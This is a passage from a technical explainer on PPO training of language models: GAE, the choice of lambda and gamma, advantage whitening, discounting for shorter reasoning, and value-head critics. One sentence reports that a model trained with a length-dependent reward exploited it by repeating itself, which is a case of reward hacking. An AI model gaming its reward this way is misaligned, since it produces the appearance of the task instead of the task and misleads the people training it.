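$$\hat g = \sum_j \delta_j \sum_{t \le j} (\gamma\lambda)^{j-t}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

GAE adds each residual to the advantage of the token that produced it and, in decaying amounts, to the advantages of all earlier tokens. At a lambda of 0.95, token 3's residual of 0.4 adds 0.38 to token 2's advantage, which more than cancels token 2's own −0.3. At a lambda of 0.5, it adds only 0.2. The amount depends only on the distance between the tokens, so token 2 receives this credit whether or not it helped cause the recovery.

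Training systems often pack several responses into one row to avoid wasting computation on padding, so the code must keep one response's advantages from depending on the next response. In the implementation that Lambert prints, a marker that equals zero at terminal tokens removes both the critic's next prediction and the running sum. If we packed two copies of the example response into a row without this marker, the advantage of the first copy's last token would include the value of the second copy's prompt and the advantage of the second copy's first token. At a lambda of 0.95, the last token's advantage would be 1.10 instead of 0.20.

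### What happens when lambda is 1

If gamma and lambda are both 1, the whole sum telescopes. With a single reward $R$ at the end, this leaves

$$\hat A_t = R - \hat V(s_t)$$

The later predictions have disappeared, and the critic affects a token's advantage only through its prediction just before that token. The final reward is the same for every token, so neighbouring tokens differ only by the change in predicted value:

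$$\hat A_t - \hat A_{t+1} = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

In the example, token 2's advantage is 0.4 and token 3's is 0.7, so token 2's residual is the difference, −0.3. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to argue that changes in the critic's predictions along a response matter more for relative credit than the accuracy of each individual prediction. For example, a critic whose predictions are all 0.2 too high still ranks the tokens of a response correctly.

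When $\lambda$ is below 1, the difference between neighbouring tokens' advantages, $\hat A_t - \hat A_{t+1}$, is the change in predicted value minus $(1-\lambda)\hat A_{t+1}$, so it also depends on the next token's advantage. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.5, the predicted value falls by 0.3 from token 2 to token 3, and token 3's advantage is 0.5, the difference is −0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.55.

As long as the critic's predictions stay between 0 and 1, a lambda of 1 gives every token in a correct response a positive advantage and every token in an incorrect one a negative advantage. The drop in the critic's prediction at token 2 then shows up only in the average over many samples. Suppose the critic is exactly right, so the chance of success is 0.6 before token 2 and 0.3 after it. Then 30% of the responses that continue from this token succeed and give it an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The other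 70% fail and give it 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. The average is −0.3, which is the true advantage. Training reinforces token 2 in the example because that response was one of the 30% that succeed.

### The critic as a baseline

With lambda at 1, the average gradient is correct even if the critic isn't. To prove this, let $b(s_t)$ be any function of the prefix. Subtracting it from the return changes the gradient at token $t$ by $-b(s_t)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The average of this change over the policy's possible next tokens is minus the following quantity:

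$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\, b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = b(s_t) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = b(s_t)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first equality holds because the gradient of a log probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, and because $b(s_t)$ is the same for every next token, so it factors out of the sum. The rest follows because the probabilities sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This is true at every prefix, so it is also true on average over prefixes.

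The proof holds however inaccurate $b$ is, but it requires $b$ to be independent of the sampled token. PPO therefore computes the advantages before it trains the critic on the same batch. Schulman and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the critic trains first and memorizes the batch. In the five-token example, it would predict 1 before every token, so all five residuals would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from a correct response.

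### The critic as a bootstrap

With lambda below 1, the advantage also contains the critic's predictions for later prefixes. Using these predictions in place of observed rewards is called bootstrapping. The proof doesn't apply to it because the next prefix $s_{t+1}$ includes the sampled token $a_t$, so $\hat V(s_{t+1})$ can differ between candidate tokens and can't move outside the sum.

For example, suppose a policy chooses between two tokens, A and B, with a probability of 0.5 each, and one more token then finishes the response. The true chance of success is 0.8 after A and 0.4 after B. The critic correctly predicts 0.6 before the choice, but it ranks the two tokens in the wrong order, predicting 0.5 after A and 0.7 after B.

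| Lambda | Average advantage of A | Average advantage of B | Expected gradient for A's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.95 | 0.185 | −0.185 | 0.093 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.100 |

The correct gradient is 0.1. With lambda at 0, the policy learns to prefer the worse token, and collecting more samples would make this more certain. With lambda at 0.5, the gradient has the right direction but is a quarter of the correct size. Changing the critic's prediction *before* the choice from 0.6 to any other number would shift both advantages by the same amount and leave the last column unchanged.

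The same split between harmless and harmful errors holds for responses of any length. Let $e(s)$ be the critic's error at a prefix, meaning its prediction minus the true value. Putting the errors into the GAE formula with gamma at 1 and collecting terms gives

$$\hat A_t = \hat A_t^{\text{exact}} - e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{l-1}\, e(s_{t+l})$$

where $\hat A_t^{\text{exact}}$ is what GAE would give with an exact critic. The error at the current prefix, $e(s_t)$, is part of the baseline and does no harm on average. The errors at later prefixes can bias the gradient, because the sampled token influences which prefixes come later.

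If the critic is exact, every lambda gives the same expected gradient, because the residual of each later token averages to zero over the policy's choices at that prefix, whatever its weight. If the critic is wrong, only a lambda of 1 guarantees an unbiased gradient, since the factor $1-\lambda$ that multiplies the critic's later errors is then zero. A smaller lambda can still happen to be unbiased, for instance if the critic is wrong by the same amount after every possible next token.

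An error that is the same at every prefix can still matter. If the critic is too high by $c$ throughout, the advantage is off by $-c\lambda^{T-t}$. With $c$ at 0.1 and lambda at 0.95, this is −0.060 for a token with 10 tokens still to come, but only −0.008 for a token with 50 to come. A critic that is uniformly too high therefore slightly favors tokens that lead to longer responses. With lambda at 1, the error is $-c$ at every length, so this bias disappears.

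Wei and colleagues summarize the trade-off with a standard decomposition. If $\hat g_B$ is the gradient estimated from a batch of $B$ responses and $g$ is the true gradient, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_B - g\|^2 = \|\text{bias}\|^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{B}$$

The variance here is for the estimate from a single response. Averaging over a larger batch reduces this variance but not the bias from an imperfect critic, so bootstrapping from such a critic is easier to justify when batches are small.

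### What a smaller lambda gains

Some bias is worth accepting because residuals from far ahead are mostly noise when estimating the current token's advantage. Schulman and colleagues explain this using reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. In their interpretation, the critic replaces the single late reward with the residuals, which act as immediate rewards. With an exact critic, a token's effect on the outcome appears entirely in its own residual, and later residuals add no information about it. With a reasonably good critic, most of the effect should appear in that residual and the ones soon after it. It then makes sense to discount later residuals steeply, and the factor $\gamma\lambda$ roughly cuts off those more than $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ tokens away.

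An exact critic is especially useful in text generation because each token leads to only one new prefix. A robot's residuals would still be noisy with an exact critic, since the same action can lead to different states. With lambda at 0, token 2 would get an advantage of exactly −0.3 every time the policy chose it at that prefix. With lambda at 1, its advantage would be 0.4 or −0.6 depending on what came afterwards, with the same mean but a variance of 0.21.

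How much noise a smaller lambda removes depends on how the residuals vary together. *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a simple model in which every residual has the same variance $\kappa$ and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. Applying it to GAE with gamma at 1 gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat A_t) = \kappa\left[(1-\rho)\sum_l \lambda^{2l} + \rho\Big(\sum_l \lambda^l\Big)^2\right]$$

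With 1,000 tokens left, the variances in units of $\kappa$ are:

| Lambda | Uncorrelated residuals | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 49 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100,900 |

For a sum of 1,000 uncorrelated residuals, lowering lambda from 1 to 0.95 cuts the variance by a factor of about 100. If each pair of residuals has a correlation of 0.1, the factor rises to about 2,000, because the sum has almost half a million pairs and their weak correlations together add a lot of variance when lambda is 1.

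These figures overstate the gain for a response with a single score of 0 or 1. At a lambda of 1, the advantage is the score minus a number fixed by the prefix, so given the prefix its variance can't exceed 0.25 however long the response is. The assumption of a constant $\kappa$ fails because, with an exact critic, the residuals are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the score, so their average variance has to shrink as responses get longer. The number of tokens whose updates share the noise does grow with length. Wei and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient computed from the raw score is at most proportional to the number of tokens if the score is bounded and each token's log-probability gradient is bounded in size on average.

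A single correlation for all pairs is also a poor description of a critic's mistakes. A critic that reacts too slowly to new evidence does produce positively correlated residuals, because its estimate keeps moving in the same direction for many tokens. But an isolated error enters two neighbouring residuals with opposite signs. Suppose the true value before token 3 was 0.65 and the critic's 0.3 was just a mistake. The residuals of tokens 2 and 3 should then have been 0.05 and 0.05, not −0.3 and 0.4. Correcting the mistake changes the advantages as follows:

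| Token | Lambda 0.5, with the mistake | Lambda 0.5, corrected | Lambda 1, with the mistake | Lambda 1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.163 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

With lambda at 1, the two wrong residuals cancel for the earlier tokens. The mistake then affects only token 3, where it acts as a baseline error and is harmless on average. With lambda at 0.5, the residuals cancel only partly, and token 2's advantage has the wrong sign. Lowering lambda reduces the noise from the rest of the response but adds more of the critic's own noise. If the critic's errors at different prefixes are independent with variance $s^2$, they add about $2s^2/(1+\lambda)$ to the variance of an advantage in a long response, which is twice as much at a lambda of 0 as at a lambda of 1.

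Schulman and colleagues considered replacing the value function with a learned Q-function, which predicts the return after a particular action. They decided against it partly because using a Q-function on its own is equivalent to setting lambda to 0, which they found too biased for their robot tasks. A critic that predicts the values of prefixes works with any lambda, so one can tune the balance between the two sources of noise and the amount of bias.

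### Advantage normalization

Many PPO implementations change the advantages once more before the policy update. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, write the step, called batch-wise advantage normalization or whitening, as

$$\tilde A_t = \frac{\hat A_t - \bar A}{\sigma_A}$$

where $\bar A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the token advantages in the batch. According to Brown and colleagues, the PPO implementation in TRL, an open-source library for training language models, includes this step and describes it as important.

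Advantage whitening resembles reward whitening, but it happens after GAE rather than before, and it usually removes the mean without adding it back. Huang and colleagues' whitening function can either remove the mean or keep it, and removes it by default. GRPO also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but it calculates them separately for each prompt from whole-response scores, whereas PPO calculates them over the tokens of many prompts.

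A response's normalized advantages depend on what else is in the batch. The table shows the example's advantages at a lambda of 1, normalized first with its five tokens as the entire batch and then together with a second five-token response. The second response fails after the critic makes the same five predictions, and its raw advantages are −0.5, −0.6, −0.3, −0.7 and −0.8.

| Token | Raw advantage | Normalized alone | Normalized with the failed response |
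|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.12 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.63 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.70 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −1.28 | 0.53 |

If the batch contains only the correct response, subtracting the mean advantage of 0.42 makes the advantages of tokens 2, 4 and 5 negative. Adding the failed response lowers the mean to −0.08, so all five of the correct response's advantages stay positive. In a large batch with a reasonable critic, outcomes better and worse than it predicted should roughly balance, so the mean is close to zero and few advantages change sign. The mean can be far from zero if the policy has improved and the critic's predictions don't yet reflect that.

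Subtracting a fixed number from every advantage would just add another harmless baseline. The batch mean isn't quite fixed, since it depends on the tokens the policy sampled, but each token makes up only a tiny part of a large batch. Subtracting the mean can still change an advantage's sign, which matters in an individual update. Qi and colleagues point out that the policy can learn to avoid a token that had a small positive advantage, and they argue that this hampers exploration.

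The division keeps the typical advantage at the same size throughout training, which makes it easier to use one learning rate for tasks with different reward scales. But it also discards the information in that size. Suppose the policy solves nearly every prompt and the critic predicts this accurately, so the advantages have a standard deviation of only 0.01. Normalization then multiplies them by 100, including any part that comes from critic error. Qi and colleagues argue that updates should fade out as the policy approaches the optimum, and they recommend using the raw advantages. The effect on training is probably weaker than a factor of 100 suggests because, as Wei and colleagues note, common optimizers such as AdamW already make update size largely independent of gradient size.

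## Why gamma is set to one, and how lambda was chosen

GAE multiplies each later residual by a power of $\gamma\lambda$, but the two settings have different effects. Lambda appears only in the advantage estimate, whereas gamma also appears inside each residual, where it determines what the critic has to predict. With an exact critic, every lambda gives the same expected gradient, but lowering gamma changes the gradient even then, because it changes what training maximizes.

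Suppose a policy can solve a problem with a quick solution that takes 100 tokens and is correct 60% of the time, or a careful one that takes 1,000 tokens and is correct 80% of the time. With gamma at 1, the careful solution is worth 0.8 and the quick one 0.6. With gamma at 0.999, the careful solution is worth only 0.29 at the first token and the quick one 0.54, so training favors the quick solution. The two are worth the same at a gamma of about 0.9997. With gamma at 1 and an exact critic, no choice of lambda would make training favor the quick solution.

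In the GAE paper, Schulman and colleagues presented gamma as a second way to reduce noise in problems whose real goal has no discount. On that view, setting gamma below 1 introduces bias but doesn't change the goal, though the policy learns the same thing under either interpretation.

### What a discount does to a single final score

If a response of $T$ tokens earns one score $R$ at the end and there is no KL penalty, the return at token $t$ is

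$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} R$$

The table shows how much of the score is left at various distances.

| Gamma | 10 tokens away | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Gamma can also be read as a risk of interruption. If generation broke off after each token with probability $1-\gamma$, and an interrupted response earned nothing, the expected score would equal the discounted score. A gamma of 0.999 corresponds to an interruption after 1,000 tokens on average, so the policy does better if it reaches its answer sooner.

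This makes a discount a length penalty, but only on successes, because a failed response with a score of 0 is worth 0 at any length. If failures scored −1 instead, a discount would favor long failures by shrinking the punishment. The discount also weakens the training signal for early tokens. In a correct response of 10,000 tokens with gamma at 0.999, the last thousand tokens have returns above 0.36, but the first token has a return of 0.00005. The policy may choose its approach in the first few hundred tokens, where PPO would have almost nothing to reinforce.

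Discounting makes more sense in tasks that never end. If a robot can earn up to 1 point per step forever, the sum of its rewards can be infinite, which leaves no way to compare two good policies. A gamma of 0.99 caps the discounted sum at 100. A text response ends at an end-of-text token or a length limit, and its score counts once, so the sum is finite without discounting. With scores of 0 and 1, the undiscounted objective is also the policy's accuracy, which is usually what people want to improve. Yuan and colleagues describe a gamma of 1 as common practice in learning from human feedback.

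Even with gamma set to 1, other parts of training can discourage long responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, argues that a per-token KL penalty in the reward can do this implicitly, because PPO maximizes the sum of rewards and the penalty for drifting from the reference model adds up across tokens. The length limit has a similar effect, since a response cut off at the limit usually receives no reward.

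### Discounting to shorten reasoning

Since a discount favors short solutions, it can also be used deliberately to save tokens. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this need not cost any accuracy. Let $p$ be a policy's chance of success and $L$ the average length of its successful responses. They show that for gamma close to 1, the expected discounted score is approximately

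$$p\,\big[1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big]$$

As gamma approaches 1, differences in $p$ outweigh differences in length, so length only decides between equally accurate policies. Ayoub and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has a threshold for gamma below 1. For any gamma above that threshold, the best policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful responses.

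The theorem guarantees that a safe gamma exists, but the safe range may be very narrow. The approximation error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}(H-1)(H-2)(1-\gamma)^2$, where $H$ is the maximum length. With a limit of 4,096 tokens and a gamma of 0.999, this bound is 8.4, which is useless because the quantity being approximated lies between 0 and 1. A gamma of 0.99999 lowers the bound to 0.0008, but discounting then reduces the score of a successful 1,000-token response by only 1%. In the two-solution example, even a gamma of 0.999 makes the policy give up 20 percentage points of accuracy.

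For this reason, Ayoub and colleagues chose gamma by experiment. They searched for the setting that gave the shortest responses while accuracy on the training problems stayed at least as high as without a discount. Their reward for a whole response is

$$\gamma^{K} r^{e} + r^{f}$$

where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens, $r^e$ is the score for correctness and $r^f$ is a reward for following the required format. The discount therefore leaves out the formatting and the final answer. When they discounted the entire response instead, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by about 0.5% to 1%, because the model sometimes dropped the tags that the checker needed, or even zeros from long numbers. They also used a KL penalty with a regularly updated reference policy, to keep the policy from suddenly learning to stop early and forgetting how to reason.

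The training algorithm was GRPO rather than PPO. The results on the test problems, averaged over three training runs per model, were:

| Test | Model | Accuracy without discount | Accuracy with discount | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K (grade school) | Llama 3 8B | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| MATH (competition) | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
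| MATH (competition) | Llama 3 8B | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |

Responses became 13% to 22% shorter with almost no change in accuracy. Two larger models, trained and tested on harder problems, gave responses that were 14% to 43% shorter. With the discount, they were more accurate on three of the four tests and slightly less accurate on the fourth. The biggest gains, about ten points, were on AMC 2023, a small set of competition problems, so they could partly be luck. In a separate experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, lowering gamma more shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

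GRPO may be part of the reason that a mild discount had such a clear effect. Suppose gamma is 0.9999 and a group contains two correct responses, with 100 and 200 reasoning tokens. Their discounted scores are 0.990 and 0.980, which GRPO normalizes to advantages of +1 and −1. The advantages stay this large however close gamma is to 1, as long as it is below 1. When a group contains both correct and incorrect responses, correctness affects the advantages more than length does. The pressure to be brief is therefore strongest on prompts that the policy always solves. PPO doesn't normalize within a prompt, and it discounts each token by its own distance from the end, so these results may not carry over to it.

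They may not carry over to long chains of thought either, because the average response in these experiments had fewer than 1,300 tokens even without a discount.

### Separate discounts for different rewards

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used discounts with PPO for a different purpose. They first fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters on long solutions from a stronger reasoning model, then trained it with a reward that depended partly on length. Correct answers received a higher reward if they were short, and wrong answers a smaller penalty if they were long. With enough training, the model exploited this on hard questions by repeating itself instead of solving them, so they penalized tokens in repeated phrases.

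A repetition penalty concerns specific tokens, so there is little reason to blame text from thousands of tokens earlier. The reward for a correct answer is different, because a good decision near the start may be what made the answer possible. Yeo and colleagues gave each type of reward its own gamma:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_l \sum_m \gamma_m^l\, r_{m,t+l} - \hat V(s_t)$$

where $m$ runs over the types of reward. Lambda is 1 here, so the formula is just the discounted return minus the critic's prediction. With a gamma of 0.99 for repetition, a penalty counts for 0.37 at a token 100 places earlier and for practically nothing 1,000 places earlier.

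Their results for different combinations, in percent correct, were:

| Gamma for correctness | Gamma for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
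| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

Discounting the correctness reward matters much more than discounting the repetition penalty. With a gamma of 0.999 on correctness, the model did worse on three of the four tests than it had before reinforcement learning, and with 0.99 it did worse on all four. For the repetition penalty, a gamma of 0.999 beat a gamma of 1 on three tests, but 0.99 beat it on only one.

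The low discount factors also changed how the model reasoned. Yeo and colleagues counted how often it wrote "alternatively" as a rough measure of switching to a new approach. The count rose as the gamma for correctness fell, and the model abandoned approaches that didn't quickly lead to an answer. They hypothesize that only the tokens shortly before a correct answer received much reward, so the intermediate steps were undervalued. This is consistent with how discounting works, but they did not test it separately.

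The two studies seem to disagree about whether discounting is harmful, but they applied it differently. Ayoub and colleagues tuned gamma to preserve accuracy and gave every token in a response the same discounted score. Yeo and colleagues tried round values of gamma on a model that wrote long chains of thought, and their method gave early tokens much less credit than late ones. Yeo and colleagues' results are more relevant to PPO on long responses, and they support a gamma of 1 for the correctness reward.

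### Where the lambda of 0.95 came from

Lambda was chosen less deliberately than gamma. In the GAE paper, Schulman and colleagues tried different values of lambda on a standard control problem, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and the policy improved fastest with values between 0.92 and 0.98. The PPO paper then used a gamma of 0.99 and a lambda of 0.95 for both simulated robots and Atari games.

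*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which brought PPO to language models, set gamma to 1 but left most other PPO settings at the software's defaults, including a lambda of 0.95. Stiennon and colleagues used the same values for summarization, and Ouyang and colleagues applied no discount when they trained InstructGPT. The early researchers therefore reconsidered gamma for text but seem to have inherited lambda. By 2025, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, most open-source implementations of PPO set lambda to 0.95 by default.

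Yuan and colleagues point out that the original reason for setting lambda to 0.95 doesn't apply well to text. In the robot and Atari tasks, rewards arrive throughout an episode and add up, so the return varies a lot and that variance must be reduced. A language model's response earns a single score, which doesn't accumulate.

Nearby residuals also contain more observed rewards in robotics than in text. A simulated robot usually receives a reward at each of its next 20 steps, while the next 20 tokens of a long response usually bring none, apart from any KL penalties. Relying on nearby residuals therefore means relying partly on observed rewards in robotics, but almost entirely on the critic in text.

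### What 0.95 means for text

With gamma at 1 and lambda at 0.95, the weight on a residual halves about every 14 tokens, or part of a sentence, because $0.95^{13.5} \approx 0.5$. The final residual, the only one that contains the score, has a weight of 0.006 in the advantage estimate for a token 100 places earlier. How much this matters depends on the length of the response.

| Response length | Weight of the final residual at the first token | Share of tokens where its weight is at least 0.01 |
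|---|---|---|
| 53 tokens | 0.07 | 100% |
| 1,000 tokens | 6 × 10⁻²³ | 9% |
| 10,000 tokens | about 10⁻²²³ | 0.9% |

The first row shows the length that Huang and colleagues used for summaries. At that length, the score still has some direct influence on every token, which may be why a lambda of 0.95 caused no obvious trouble in the early work. In a response of 10,000 tokens, only about the last 90 get a noticeable direct signal from the score.

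A tiny weight on the distant score isn't a problem if the critic is accurate, because the score then adds only noise. Lambda determines how soon after an error the critic's prediction must drop for the drop to count much against the token that caused it. Suppose a policy makes an error that lowers its chance of success by 0.5. With lambda at 0.95, if the critic's prediction drops ten tokens later, the drop contributes −0.30 to the advantage of the token that caused the error. If the prediction drops only after 100 tokens, when the error leads to an absurd result, it contributes −0.003. With lambda at 1, the drop would contribute −0.5 in both cases, but it would also contribute −0.5 to every other token before it.

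Long reasoning makes it hard for a critic to detect errors promptly. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that predicting the final reward from a partial response is already difficult, and becomes harder when the model reflects and may revise or contradict what it wrote earlier. A mistake that the policy will probably correct barely lowers its chance of success, so a good critic would have to predict both the mistake's effect and whether the policy will correct it.

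### Evidence for a lambda of one

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Back to Basics*. They used PPO to train a Llama model with seven billion parameters on a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless assistant replies, with lambda set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. Reward during training was highest at a lambda of 1 and fell steadily as lambda decreased.

Their explanation is that the gradient isn't very noisy. A pretrained and fine-tuned model has a huge vocabulary but puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so it makes no sense to accept bias in exchange for less variance. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the performance of a low lambda also depends on the critic's accuracy. With an exact critic, a lambda of 0 should have been the best choice. The result therefore shows that bootstrapping from this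 critic did more harm than good, which could be because the noise was low, the critic was poor, or both.

Ahmadian and colleagues also group a lambda of 0.95 with 1 as settings that introduce little bias. By the arithmetic above, that is reasonable only for very short replies. They measured the training reward, which can rise while the text gets worse, as happened in Huang and colleagues' runs with very high KL divergences.

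In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied long reasoning by applying PPO directly to Qwen2.5 base models, without fine-tuning them first. They rewarded a response with 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise, set gamma and lambda to 1, and used no KL penalty. The training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8 with a lambda of 1, but rose more slowly and fluctuated with a lambda of 0.95, which also made response length unstable. A lambda of 1 also worked better in a second set of experiments, which started from a Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned on reasoning examples. The paper also reports, without giving figures, that a gamma below 1 shortened responses and made final performance hard to improve, which agrees with Yeo and colleagues' results.

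Hu and colleagues' largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 48.1% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 92.2% on MATH500. DeepSeek trained a model from the same base with GRPO, which scored 47.0% and 91.6%. Hu and colleagues needed a tenth as many training steps. Their results show that PPO with gamma and lambda at 1 can work at a large scale. The comparison is weak evidence about lambda itself, because the two projects also differed in their data, algorithm and batch size.

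Two features of Hu and colleagues' setup probably favored a lambda of 1. Each training step used 8,192 responses, 64 for each of 128 prompts. Averaging over a batch that large removes much of the extra noise from a lambda of 1, but none of the bias from a lambda of 0.95. The critic also began with a randomly initialized output layer, so its first predictions were meaningless. With a lambda of 1, they would only be a bad baseline, but with a lambda of 0.95 they would make up most of the advantage for all but the last tokens. This could explain some of the slow start at 0.95, but not the fluctuations later in training.

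The third comparison, in an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, tests PPO against GRPO on the MATH problems using DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.4 billion for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a lambda of 0.95 and came close to it with a lambda of 1. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as a reason to prefer GRPO, since PPO needed tuning as well as an additional model. The result also means that comparing the two algorithms with PPO at its default lambda can greatly understate how well PPO can perform.

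A lambda of 1 brings PPO close to GRPO, since both methods then weight each token by the final score minus a baseline. If the critic's predictions hardly change along a response, the two methods give almost the same advantages apart from scaling. Similar results from both might therefore mean the critic added little information about individual tokens.

### What the three comparisons have in common

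In all three comparisons, which start from a pretrained model and give each response one score at the end, a lambda of 1 works better than 0.95. The agreement is more convincing because the tasks are so different. Ahmadian and colleagues trained on assistant replies with a learned reward model, whereas the other two comparisons used mathematics or reasoning problems with answers that a rule can check. Hu and colleagues' models wrote increasingly long chains of thought as training went on, and the decay arithmetic predicts that 0.95 does the most harm on long responses. But a lambda of 1 also did better on the ordinary assistant replies in Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison, so extreme length can't be the whole explanation.

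The critics are harder to compare. Hu and colleagues trained theirs for 12 optimization steps for each policy step, at five times the policy's learning rate. A more accurate critic would make a low lambda less harmful, so these results don't establish a single best lambda for all critics.

None of the three tried a value between 0.95 and 1, although behavior varies widely within this range. The weights halve every 69 tokens at a lambda of 0.99, and every 693 tokens at 0.999. The experiments show that 0.95 is too low for these tasks, but a little bootstrapping over a longer distance might still work better than none. Methods that raise lambda with response length are an attempt to use this range.

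PPO implementations commonly use the same lambda for the critic's training targets as for the policy's advantages, so lowering it can also make the critic worse. If a run with a lambda of 0.95 fails, the cause might be the policy's advantages, the critic's targets, or both. Yuan and colleagues suspected the targets, and used a lambda of 1 for the critic while keeping 0.95 for the policy.

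## How the token-level critic is built and trained

The critic is usually a language model with a different output layer. In an ordinary language model, the transformer turns each position in the text into a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and the output layer turns that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The critic's output layer, called the value head, turns it into a single number:

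$$\hat V(s_t) = w^\top h_t + b$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state at the last token of the prefix $s_t$, and the critic learns the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The value head has far fewer parameters than the model's ordinary output layer. For example, the model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* has hidden states of 1,280 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its output layer has about 64 million weights, while a value head for the same model has 1,281 parameters.

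One forward pass gives a value for every prefix. The output at the last prompt token is the value of the prompt alone, the output at the first response token is the value of the prompt plus that token, and so on. Reading the values one position too late would be a serious bug, because each baseline would depend on the token it helps evaluate, and the proof that a baseline adds no bias would no longer apply.

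### One network or two

The value head can be attached to the policy's own network or to a separate one. A separate critic needs its own memory for training, which in a common setup is 16 bytes per parameter: 16-bit weights and gradients, a 32-bit copy of the weights, and two 32-bit running averages for the Adam optimizer. A critic with seven billion parameters therefore adds about 112 GB, not counting activations. Besta and colleagues also note that the critic doubles the training compute, since it needs its own forward and backward passes. Attaching the value head to the policy's network avoids nearly all of this extra memory and compute.

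The drawback is that a shared network has to serve two losses at once. The optimizer minimizes a weighted sum:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + c\, L_{\text{value}}$$

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large empirical study, applies a weight $c$ to the value loss only when the policy and critic share a network, because both losses then affect the same layers. The critic learns slowly if $c$ is too small, but too large a value can let the value loss overwrite features that the policy needs to generate text. This is probably most likely early in training, when a new value head makes large errors.

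The 2019 researchers used one network for both the policy and the critic. Stiennon and colleagues compared this with two separate networks on summarization, and the separate networks reached a clearly higher reward. They attribute this to separate parameters keeping early value updates from partly destroying the pretrained policy. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) reports a similar result for a method that learns from a fixed dataset instead of fresh samples. Its models beat a supervised baseline in 72% or 77% of side-by-side comparisons with two networks, depending on the variant, but in only 58% or 56% with one.

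Sharing can still make sense if a second network won't fit in memory. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), a policy with 280 billion parameters shares its network with the value function. The first 64 of its 80 layers are frozen, so neither loss can change them. The value head is a small network with two hidden layers rather than a single linear layer.

Another option is to train only the value head and leave the policy's hidden states unchanged. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) does this to estimate, partway through a response, whether the answer will be correct. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) estimates one baseline per response for reinforcement learning, partly from the policy's hidden states during the reasoning. It takes those hidden states from a second response to the same prompt, because otherwise the baseline would depend on the tokens it is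 used to evaluate. A token-level critic doesn't need a second response because it reads only the text before each token.

### Where the critic's initial weights come from

Lambert lists three starting points for the critic:

| Starting point | In its favor | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Already turns text into scores on the right scale | Learned to score only complete responses |
| Supervised model with a new value head | Understands text, and available without a reward model | Knows nothing about scores yet |
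| Completely new weights | Inherits no errors | Has to learn language from the reinforcement learning data |

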